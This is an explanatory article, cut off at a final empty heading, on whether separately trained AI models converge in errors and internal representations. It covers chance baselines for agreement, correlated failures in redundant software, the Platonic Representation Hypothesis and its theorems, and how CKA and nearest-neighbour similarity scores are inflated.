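# Do independently trained AI models converge on the same solutions?

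## What convergence means and how agreement is compared with chance

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Different companies build them, with separate staff and computers. Yet people who put the same question to several of these models often get the same answer, which is occasionally wrong, and programmers who ask several of them for a piece of software often get very similar designs. Convergence means that separately built models reach the same or closely similar solutions. It matters in practice because checking one model's answer with another is of little use if both make the same mistakes. It also raises the scientific question of whether agreement comes from the problem itself or merely from the way the industry trains its models.

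Models can converge in their representations, their answers or their engineering choices. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input such as a sentence or a picture. Two models have similar representations if they place the same inputs near each other and the same inputs far apart. Answers are what the user sees, such as the option picked on an exam question or a story written on request. A model makes engineering choices when it works as a coding agent, meaning a language model plus the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The agent has to choose a database, a library and a way of storing passwords, often when the user hasn't mentioned any of them.

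Comparing representations requires access to a network's internals, which the companies behind the leading closed models do not release. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers can compare answers just by sending the models questions. They also cite an argument that networks with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so mistakes can serve as a rough proxy for mechanism. Correct answers are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce the same sorted list.

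Agreement between different models is also distinct from agreement between one model's repeated answers. A language model picks its words partly at random, so ten runs of one prompt can give ten different answers, but all ten come from the same trained network. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the two kinds of agreement on Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities few people know offhand. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. For two answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591. On any single question, one model's repeated answers varied independently around their average, so averaging more runs cancels the random variation but leaves the model's average error, or bias, unchanged. Averaging over fifteen models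 would have shrunk the bias by a factor of 3.87 if their biases were unrelated, but the actual factor was 1.00, meaning the bias did not shrink. These were small models, so the exact numbers may not apply to frontier models.

### How independent frontier models are

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a network starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) and learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Post-training turns that text predictor into an assistant. People rate its answers, experts write or annotate examples, and further training pushes the network towards responses that score well. Human ratings are slow and expensive, as Goel and colleagues note, so developers increasingly have language models annotate the data and score the outputs instead. Distillation trains one model on the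 outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Frontier models are independent in the narrow sense that each company normally starts from its own random weights and runs its own training. But the companies draw on the same public web, including the same encyclopedias, forums and code repositories, and the people who rate answers for them reward much the same qualities. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) lists shared training data and overlapping model lineages as factors that might undermine the independence of the coding agents it compares. The paper repeats an earlier experiment with human programmers, where the corresponding concern was a shared university curriculum.

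The networks are also built alike. Nearly all are transformers, which process each word by looking back at earlier words through a mechanism called attention. Sebastian Raschka (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) with DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Meta's Llama 4 (2025) and found them surprisingly similar in structure. The changes were refinements, such as a new way of encoding word order and a more compact way of storing the information attention uses. Llama 4 closely resembles DeepSeek V3. Both split parts of the network into "experts" and run only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), though DeepSeek V3 runs nine small experts and Llama 4 Maverick runs two large ones.

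A more recent tally by Raschka, *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, covers 138 entries in a gallery of published designs. In 96 of them, groups of attention units share stored data to save memory, or the model uses a close variant of this method. A mechanism that compresses the stored data appears in 36, and one entry has no self-attention. Some entries are models derived from other models, so the tally overstates the number of separate design decisions.

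Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined much the same field in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* and concluded that attention designs are diversifying. They found that hybrids, which combine different attention or memory mechanisms, made up none of the 6 classifiable releases in 2022–2023, 9 of 25 in 2024–2025, and 17 of 27 in 2026 up to late September. Some developers have reversed course. MiniMax, for example, went from a hybrid to standard attention and then to a mix of dense and sparse attention, where sparse attention uses only selected earlier tokens. However, all eleven of the high-performing open-weight models they compared (models whose weights anyone can download) kept some way of looking up individual earlier tokens.

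The two accounts are compatible because developers differ in how they make attention to earlier text efficient but agree on most of the surrounding structure. Much of that agreement comes from copying. DeepSeek's version of sparse attention appears in 14 of the 138 entries in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, including models from Tencent, Mistral and Baidu. According to the gallery, Moonshot converted 24 layers of its Kimi K3 model to the DeepSeek method to make Kimi K3.1 Pro. So a design used by five companies may have been discovered by one and adopted by the other four. Both inventories also rely on public documentation, which leaves out the leading closed models.

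Sometimes the link between companies may be more direct. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges, mostly on coding and tool use, to MiniMax. Anthropic made the attributions itself, using network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners, and it has a commercial and political interest in the matter. If the accusation is right, some of the similarity between Claude and those companies' models comes from training on Claude's outputs. AI-written text also spreads across the web and enters later models' training data without anyone intending it.

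When two models agree, then, there are four candidate causes:

1. The problem has one good solution, and any competent solver would find it.
2. The models learned from the same data, including whatever errors and habits that data contains.
3. Similar architectures and training methods steer the models to the same solution even where the data would allow others.
4. One model descends from another's outputs, through deliberate distillation or through AI-written text in its training data.

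Several of these causes can operate at once, and telling them apart takes experiments that vary one while holding the others fixed. Observational data rarely separates them. For example, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. But models from one developer tend to share data, methods and ancestry, so this result alone doesn't show which of these causes the correlation.

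### The null baseline

Even without any of these causes, two models that are usually right will usually agree. The null baseline is the agreement or similarity score we would expect if the two models had no relationship.

Take two unrelated models, each right on 90% of a set of yes/no questions. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and on a yes/no question two wrong answers are necessarily the same answer. The models therefore agree on 82% of the questions, so an observed agreement of 82% is no sign of convergence. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ the general formula is

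expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Raw agreement rises as models become more accurate, even if the models are unrelated. Two unrelated models with 50% accuracy agree on half of the questions, and two with 99% accuracy agree on 98%. A common correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible excess over chance. For example, two models with 90% accuracy would be expected to agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agreed on 91%, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, or half of the possible excess. Goel and colleagues start from this correction, and their measure, CAPA, extends it to questions with several options and to the probabilities that models assign to each option.

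When a question has several options, the baseline needs a further assumption about how unrelated models distribute their wrong answers, usually that they spread them evenly. Two models that are both wrong on a four-option question would then match a third of the time. But wrong answers are not equally tempting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some are closer to the truth and may attract the more accurate models, and that some questions are harder than others. Uneven difficulty is the bigger problem for the baseline.

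### When some inputs are harder than others

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled the same set of about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them. Multiplying their error rates, as if the errors were independent, predicts fewer than one such item. This gap does not by itself show that the models share something, because of a result from 1980s software engineering.

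Engineers at the time were considering N-version programming, which means running several separately written programs for one specification and taking a majority vote. They hoped that failure chances would multiply, as engineers commonly assume for hardware parts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens if the programmers really do work independently. Consider all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and let t(x) be the fraction of them that fail on input x. Now draw two programs at random. On a given input x, both fail with probability t(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

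P(both fail) = E[t²] = E[t]² + Var(t),

where E denotes the average over inputs and Var the variance. The first term, E[t]², is what simple independence predicts. The variance measures how much the chance of failure differs from one input to another. It can never be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure (ignoring inputs that never come up).

Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, with a failure chance of 0.5, and the rest never cause a failure. A random program then fails on 5% of inputs on average. If two programs' failures were independent across all inputs, they would fail together on 0.05² = 0.25% of them. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5%, ten times higher, and the difference of 2.25 percentage points is Var(t), the variance of the failure chance across inputs. The two programs fail independently on any given input, but if one fails, the input must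 be hard, which raises the chance that the other fails from 5% to 50%.

In this example the failures of the two programs correlate at 0.47. The average correlation between pairs of models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was 0.391, so uneven difficulty could in principle account for all of it. Difficulty alone does not explain which wrong answer the models give. Eckhardt and Lee group programs that fail on the same input with different outputs together with programs that produce the identical wrong output, but for AI models it is useful to distinguish the two. A coincident failure is a test input on which two or more programs written to the same specification fail, while a shared error is a case where two models give the same wrong answer. In the nine-model study, 51% of the mistakes on the items that every model got wrong were incorrect uses of the label "contradiction", which was the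 correct label for only 16.5% of items. This suggests that the models share a bias in addition to finding the same items difficult.

Ignoring difficulty can lead to a large underestimate of how many versions are needed. For one spread of difficulty that they considered reasonable, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a majority vote would need seventeen versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence formula gives five. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, trace the mistake to two meanings of "independent". Teams that never communicate develop their programs independently, but the programs do not necessarily fail independently, and a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that they did not.

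None of this rules out shared flaws in AI models, because the difficulty of an input, t(x), also depends on the process that produced the programs, as Littlewood and colleagues stress. If most of the web repeats a falsehood, questions about it will be hard for every model trained on the web and perhaps easy for a model trained on something else. The effect of shared data then appears in the formula as difficulty. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of hard inputs. The covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance, and covariance can be negative. If the hard tenth of inputs for one method does not overlap with the hard tenth for the other, the two programs never fail together, so they do better than if their failures were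 independent.

Some recent work summarizes all of this in a single number. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each error as the result of one random factor shared by all the models plus noise specific to each, and attributes the shared factor to similar data or architectures. The equation would be the same if the shared factor were question difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that one correlation coefficient could capture a risk that varies from input to input.

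The obvious remedy is to include question difficulty in the null baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) did this for two collections of test results, one covering 72 language models and the other 451. It compared a baseline in which models differ only in ability with one that also gives each question its own difficulty. With difficulty included, much of the apparent excess correlation between models shrank, and some of it reversed. But the difficulty estimates came from the same models being compared, and a different selection of models would yield different estimates. If every model in the collection has learned the same falsehood, the question will appear hard under the second baseline, and the shared error will not show up as excess correlation.

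## Theoretical reasons for independently trained networks to form similar representations

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations of capable neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks' architectures, training objectives and types of data differ. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two projections of the same events in the world. A network that models photographs well enough and one that models text well enough should therefore develop similar representations, even though neither has seen the other's data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave. Training data correspond to the shadows on the cave wall, which are all that the prisoners see of the objects casting them.

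Two networks rarely represent the same input with the same vector, and their vectors may have different numbers of entries. Huh and colleagues therefore compare kernels. A network's kernel is the table of inner products between its representations of every pair of inputs. The inner product of two vectors is large when both are long and point the same way. Two networks have the same kernel if their representations of all the inputs relate to each other in the same way.

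### Three proposed causes

The first proposed cause is that few solutions work for many tasks at once. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on ear shape alone. If it also has to name breeds, judge distances and answer questions about the scene, far fewer representations would work for all of these tasks. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text amounts to doing a very large number of tasks at once.

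Larger networks may also form more similar representations. If one representation is the best possible, small networks may each miss it in a different way, while larger ones can get closer to it because they can express more functions. But a larger network also has more ways to fit the same data, which could just as well make representations more varied. Huh and colleagues propose that a third cause, a bias towards simplicity, counters this. Explicit penalties on large weights and the training process itself both favour simple fits, and the researchers expect this bias to grow with network size.

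All three hypotheses have gaps. The argument from size assumes that a single best representation exists. The argument from tasks shows that the set of solutions shrinks, but not that it shrinks to one. Simplicity may depend on the architecture, in which case the convergence would come partly from the industry's shared use of transformers. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge a sociological explanation. Researchers often aim for human-like systems, and designs that suit the available chips tend to succeed, so models could become alike for reasons largely unrelated to reality.

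### The mutual-information argument

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about what the networks converge on. They assume an idealised world of discrete events, some of which tend to occur close together in time. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell real pairs (two observations from nearby moments) from random pairs (two observations drawn independently). It scores a pair by the inner product of the two observations' representations.

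Suppose a fraction p of the training pairs are real. The pair (a, b) then turns up as a real pair at a rate of p·P(a, b) and as a random pair at a rate of (1 − p)·P(a)·P(b), where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The best possible score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two rates:

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c, with c = log [p / (1 − p)].

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The constant c is the same for every pair.

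Suppose four scenes are equally common: a river, a river bank, a branch of a bank and a pile of banknotes. Each scene pairs with itself with probability 4/32. The river pairs with the river bank, and the bank branch with the banknotes, with probability 2/32 in each order. Every other ordered pair has probability 1/32. If scenes were paired at random, each ordered pair would have probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 2/32. The ratios of the actual probabilities to this one are 2, 1 and 1/2, and their base-2 logarithms are 1, 0 and −1. If two thirds of the training pairs are real, c is 1, and adding it to the logarithms gives inner products of 2, 1 and 0. The trained network therefore places the river and the river bank 60 degrees apart, and both at right angles to the two banking scenes.

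If each of these scenes has exactly one photograph and one word, any two of the words occur together exactly as often as the corresponding photographs. A network trained on the photographs and another trained separately on the words then learn the same inner products and distances between scenes.

This last step needs the lossless assumption. English uses "bank" for both a river bank and a bank branch. If the text uses only that word for them, "bank" makes up half of all observations and pairs with itself with probability 10/32, compared with 8/32 by chance, so its inner product with itself is log₂(1.25) + 1 = 1.32. The photo network gives the river bank and the bank branch an inner product of 0, but the word network has a single vector for both. The inner product of "river" and "bank" is 0.58, which lies between the photo network's values for the river paired with the river bank (1) and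 with the bank branch (0). More training can't remove the difference, because the missing information isn't in the text. A real language model processes whole sentences and would usually distinguish the two meanings, but the same problem arises whenever a caption leaves out something the photograph shows.

Huh and colleagues accept that images and text can't always convey the same information. A photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech, for example, and a sentence may not convey what a total solar eclipse is like. They suggest that the information two networks' inputs share, and the capacity of each network, limit how closely the networks can align. In a preliminary test, representations of images and captions aligned better when the captions were longer.

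The training objective also affects how similar the representations are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a small theoretical model, that networks trained with two different contrastive objectives agree, given large samples, on the order of the distances between inputs but not on the distances themselves. This is because each network learns an increasing function of the same relation between inputs, and that function depends on the objective.

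The word "reality" is also stronger than the mathematics justifies. The two networks share a table of how often observations occur together, and networks trained on the same misleading web pages would share a misleading table. So the argument can't distinguish convergence due to a shared world from convergence due to shared data. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make a related objection from the philosophy of mind. If a badly lit horse produces the same internal state as a dog, a correlation between states and inputs doesn't settle whether that state represents dogs or dogs-and-badly-lit-horses. Two networks can share this ambiguity, so their agreement doesn't resolve it. Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

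### Which pairs the networks learn from

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, carried the argument over to joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA learns to give similar representations to two views that its designers have paired, while a second term in the objective stops it from giving every input the same representation. They proved that JEPAs trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation, under three conditions:

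- every observation determines the state of the world, which is the lossless assumption again;
- the pairs relate the same world states in each kind of data;
- the best solution is unique up to rotation.

The last condition holds for one common form of the objective if there is a spectral gap, meaning that the weakest pattern the network has room for is clearly stronger than the strongest one it leaves out. If the pairs differ between the two kinds of data, the misalignment has an upper limit that grows with the difference and shrinks as the gap widens.

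Balestriero and LeCun also treat next-word prediction as a JEPA with badly chosen pairs. Each pair consists of the beginning and the continuation of one document, which share the writer's vocabulary and style as well as the subject. If a network uses part of its representation for style, that part has no counterpart in an image network. This could explain why language models only partly align with vision models.

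Li (2026) replied within weeks in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*. The reply considers pairs that are two views of one scene, which is how Balestriero and LeCun describe good pairs in their introduction. If each view fully determines the state of the world, both views determine the same state, so no pair links two different states. In the example above, the river would be paired only with the river, and nothing in training would push the network to place it near the river bank. Almost any arrangement is then optimal, so two perfectly trained networks could have completely unrelated representations. With 60 world states and 8-dimensional representations, the optimal solutions form a set of 436 dimensions, while the rotations of any one solution account for only 28.

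The theorem still holds if pairs can link different but related states, as its formal statement allows. Uniqueness then depends on a spectral gap in the real data, which Li notes the experiments do not establish. The experiments also use captions, which lose information. Li still accepts the experiments as evidence that some kinds of pairs produce better alignment than others.

### When the same outputs imply the same representation

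Another line of theory concerns identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable if its outputs determine its internal quantities. Neural network weights are not identifiable, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. But *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that representations can be identifiable up to a linear map.

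Their theorem covers models that compute the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have this form. There f(x) is the final representation of the text so far, and g(y) is a vector for each possible next token. Suppose two models, with representations f and f′ of M numbers each, assign the same probabilities to every output for every input. The proof is short:

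1. Take two tokens, A and B, and divide the probability of A by that of B. The sum in the denominator cancels. The ratio is the same in both models, so after taking logarithms, (g(A) − g(B))·f(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B))·f′(x).
2. Repeat this for M pairs of tokens and stack the equations into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between token vectors.
3. If L and L′ are invertible, f′(x) = A f(x) for one fixed matrix A and every input x.

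Invertibility requires at least M + 1 possible outputs whose vectors point in enough different directions. Language models should easily meet this diversity condition, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while M, the number of values in its representation, is on the order of a thousand. But the theorem covers only the final representation and applies only to two models with the same M.

It also relates models only to one another, not to the factors that generated their data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, went further and proved that an ordinary classifier recovers those factors up to a linear map. The proof assumes that each class has a central point on a sphere, that examples scatter around it in a particular way, and that a lossless function turns each point into an observation. It also assumes that the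 classifier reaches the global optimum of its objective.

Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so it matters whether nearly identical outputs guarantee similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that in general they do not. The paper measured the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It constructed pairs of models that assign high probability to the same labels but arrange the clusters of inputs for those labels differently. Lengthening the label vectors raises those probabilities without changing how either model arranges the inputs. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a similarity score that equals 1 for linearly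 related representations never rose above 0.001.

The proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the ratios between the probabilities of many tokens, including very improbable ones, to which KL divergence gives almost no weight. Two models that both assign nearly all the probability to "cat" as the next word can give "spaceship" and "chair" probabilities that differ by a large factor between the models and still have almost the same output distribution.

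Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Two training runs ended with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run and between the cars and the horses in the other. This is a milder case because the two models' outputs were not especially close (a KL divergence of about 1.1) and the representations had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten classes.

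They also defined a stricter distance between outputs, based on how the differences in log-probability vary, and proved that a small value does guarantee similar representations. The guarantee is informative only if the distance is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.0001. Their CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply. In small synthetic tests, however, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations, as expected from the argument from size.

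### Many tasks, shared attributes and minimal world models

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) made the argument from tasks precise in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. Their network receives noisy, distorted observations of a hidden point in a multidimensional space. For each task, it must estimate the probability that the point lies on one side of a flat boundary. If there are at least as many tasks as dimensions, and the boundaries face in enough different directions, a network that gets all the probabilities right must encode an estimate of the point's position. If the network also uses a standard output function, a linear map can approximately recover the position from its internal state.

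The result depends on noise, because without it the correct answer is always a plain yes or no. When there is noise, the network's confidence shows how far the point is from the boundary, and in two dimensions the distances from two non-parallel lines fix the point. Two networks trained on different sets of tasks would therefore both encode the same position. The theorem by Roeder and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it requires identical outputs. The result assumes perfect performance, though if a network's errors are independent across tasks, the error in the estimated position shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks. It is also unclear what D would be for data as broad as the text of the web.

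*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) traces alignment to the data. In its model, each object has a few attributes from a long list, and its representation is approximately the sum of one vector per attribute. An object has the same attributes for every network, but the attribute vectors, their weights and the random error differ between networks. If the attribute vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, the inner product of two objects' representations depends mostly on how many attributes the objects share.

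Two good networks will then largely agree on which objects are close neighbours, but can differ on larger distances because they weight the attributes differently. This fits the "Aristotelian" revision of the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which limits the convergence to local neighbourhoods. The model also implies that scarce data should weaken alignment, and Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models align better on common words than on rare ones. But the model assumes that every network learns the same attributes, which is much of what needs to be explained.

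Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks whether independently trained models form similar world models, which are internal descriptions of how an environment responds to actions. The paper represents a world model as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities. Different transducers can behave identically. For example, a machine that alternately prints 0 and 1 needs only two states but could have four.

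Unrestricted transducers can implement some simple behaviours in several ways that do not reduce, even approximately, to a common form. Positive results hold for two restricted families: linear transducers, whose states are vectors and whose updates are linear maps, and predictive transducers, in which the current state, the action and the output together determine the next state. If two minimal linear transducers differ only slightly in behaviour and their common form has finite dimension, both map onto that form with an error proportional to the difference. A similar guarantee holds for predictive transducers under mild extra conditions. Applying these results to real networks requires assuming that the networks contain such machines and that a bias towards simplicity makes them minimal. Earlier experiments found predictive-state structure inside trained networks, but according to Cifuentes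 nobody has yet looked for linear transducers there.

### Which differences count

These theorems all conclude that two representations are "the same", but they do not mean the same thing by it.

| Result | Main conditions | What the networks share |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Lossless views, ideal contrastive training | All distances between inputs |
| Balestriero and LeCun | Lossless views, shared pairs, a unique optimum | The representation, up to a rotation |
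| Roeder and colleagues | Identical output probabilities, diverse outputs | The final representation, up to an invertible linear map |
| Vafidis and colleagues | Enough noisy tasks, perfect performance | Linear access to the same hidden position |
| Bangachev and colleagues | Same attributes, little noise | Approximately, which inputs are close neighbours |
| Cifuentes | Similar behaviour, minimal machines of a restricted kind | An approximate map to a common machine |

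A general linear map, unlike a rotation, can change the distances between inputs, and therefore which inputs are nearest neighbours. Suppose one model places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the second is nearest to the first. If another model's representation is the same except that the horizontal axis is stretched by a factor of three, the second input is at (3, 0) and the third is now nearest to the first. Two models' representations can therefore match exactly up to a linear map, as in the theorem by Roeder and colleagues, and still have different nearest neighbours.

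*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the platonic representation hypothesis can't be assessed until its proponents say which transformations count as mere changes of description. If any invertible linear map counts, the hypothesis can become trivial. With 1,000 test inputs and representations of 4,000 numbers, some linear map will turn almost any set of representations into any other, so even unrelated networks would count as matching. If only rotations, reflections and shifts count, the networks must agree on absolute distances, which Yao and colleagues think models of different widths and objectives generally can't do. Most published measurements fall between these two extremes and also ignore overall scale. Two networks can also agree on one set of test inputs and differ on another.

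*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calls the hypothesis's notion of convergence underspecified. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a claim of convergence "up to some transform" that researchers can formalise in various ways.

The objection is stronger against the informal slogan than against the mathematics. The idealised argument by Huh and colleagues gives a definite answer, because the constant c cancels when one computes distances from inner products, so every distance is the same in both networks. Shi and colleagues rank this as the strongest of the possible criteria. The main empirical evidence for the hypothesis, however, is that networks share nearest neighbours, which they rank near the bottom. Equal distances guarantee shared neighbours, but networks can share neighbours even when almost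 every distance differs.

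## Measurements of similarity between models' internal representations

Most researchers who compare two networks' representations use one of two scores. One depends on all the pairwise relations among a set of inputs, and the other depends only on which inputs are close together. The two scores can give different results for the same pair of models, which is the source of much of the dispute over the platonic representation hypothesis.

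### Two similarity scores

Both scores start by running the same n inputs through two models. This gives each model a table with one row per input and one column per value in the representation. Call the tables X and Y after subtracting each column's average. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its common linear form, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to computing the inner products between all pairs of inputs in each model and measuring how well the two sets match. CKA is 1 if they are proportional, and 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it along one axis generally does not.

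The mutual nearest neighbours score (mKNN) lists the k inputs nearest to each input in each model and averages the share that appears in both lists:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where A(i) and B(i) are the two models' lists for input i. Exact distances don't matter here.

Suppose three models each represent six inputs by a single number:

| Input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
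| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| car | 10 | 20 | 7 |
| bus | 11 | 21 | 14 |
| rose | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| tulip | 21 | 11 | 21 |

When each model represents an input with one number, CKA is the squared correlation between two models' columns. Models A and B group the inputs into the same pairs but order the pairs differently, so with k = 1 their mKNN is 1 while their CKA is 0.25. Models A and C put all six inputs in the same order, and their CKA is 0.84. But only the cat and the tulip keep the same nearest neighbour, so their mKNN is 2/6, or 0.33.

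### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using mKNN with k = 10. They rated each model by how many of 19 image-classification tasks its representations could solve. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to one another than models that solved few were. However, 60 of the 78 models were ResNets, an older type of image network, trained with contrastive objectives, and many of these were trained on synthetic images. Some weak models may therefore have differed from the strong ones because of unusual training data.

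The better-known measurement compared language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The score measured how much an image's nearest neighbours in the vision model overlapped with its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, again with k = 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers trained in different ways, for example to classify images, fill in hidden parts of them, or match them with captions (CLIP). Since nobody knew in advance which layers would be similar, Huh and colleagues compared the layers of one model with those of the other and kept the highest score.

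Language models that were better at predicting web text were more similar to the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models were also more similar to language models. CLIP models were the most similar, as one would expect from their training on captions, but lost some of this similarity after further training on classification.

In a separate test on about 20 colours, Huh and colleagues built one map from how often pixel colours occur near each other in photographs, and others from language models' representations of colour words. Both kinds of map roughly matched the layout of human colour perception.

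The scores for images and captions reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so the two models shared fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours on average. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours on average, so the similarity is real, but Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses mKNN after first trying CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. The paper's reason is that CKA also depends on the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not be important. That is sensible, but a trend is less convincing if researchers choose the measure after seeing which one shows it.

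### How width and depth inflate the scores

More capable models are usually wider (more values in each representation) and deeper (more layers). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that both properties can raise similarity scores even when two representations are unrelated.

For a fixed number of inputs, the CKA expected between unrelated models rises with their width. Suppose that two models each represent n inputs by d independent random numbers with variance 1. The sample covariance between a value in one model and a value in the other averages zero, but its square averages 1/(n − 1). Up to a constant, the numerator of CKA is the sum of these squares over all d² pairs of values, so it averages about d²/n. On the same scale, the denominator averages about d + d²/n. The ratio is d/(n + d), or roughly d/n when d is much smaller than n. With 1,024 inputs, this null baseline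 is 0.11 for 128 values, 0.5 for 1,024 values and 0.8 for 4,096 values.

This happens because long random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. In both models, the only large inner products are those of each input with itself, so the two sets of inner products look alike. Real representations are less evenly spread than random vectors, which lowers the baseline but doesn't remove it. In the models that Huh and colleagues compared, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8.

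Searching for the best-matching layers tends to inflate similarity scores more for deeper models, because they have more layer pairs to compare. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of 100. The expected excess grows slowly, at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, but deeper models also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width add up.

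The proposed correction estimates the null baseline by breaking the link between images and captions:

1. Shuffle the captions, so that each image has a random caption, and use the same shuffle in every layer.
2. Compute the scores for all layer pairs and keep the highest, exactly as for the real pairs.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
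4. If the real score s is above τ, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise report zero.

A CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and zero if the threshold is 0.65.

mKNN needs much less correction. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a chance of k/(n − 1) of being among its k neighbours in the other. With n = 1,024 and k = 10, the baseline is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, however wide the models are.

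The correction affected the two scores very differently for 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model in the setup of Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while that for mKNN hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. For a version of CKA that leaves out each input's inner product with itself, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than shuffled pairs by either kind of score. So the evidence that vision and language models have something in common still holds after the correction, which mainly weakens the evidence that their global similarity grows with capability.

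### Agreement on neighbours and agreement on distances

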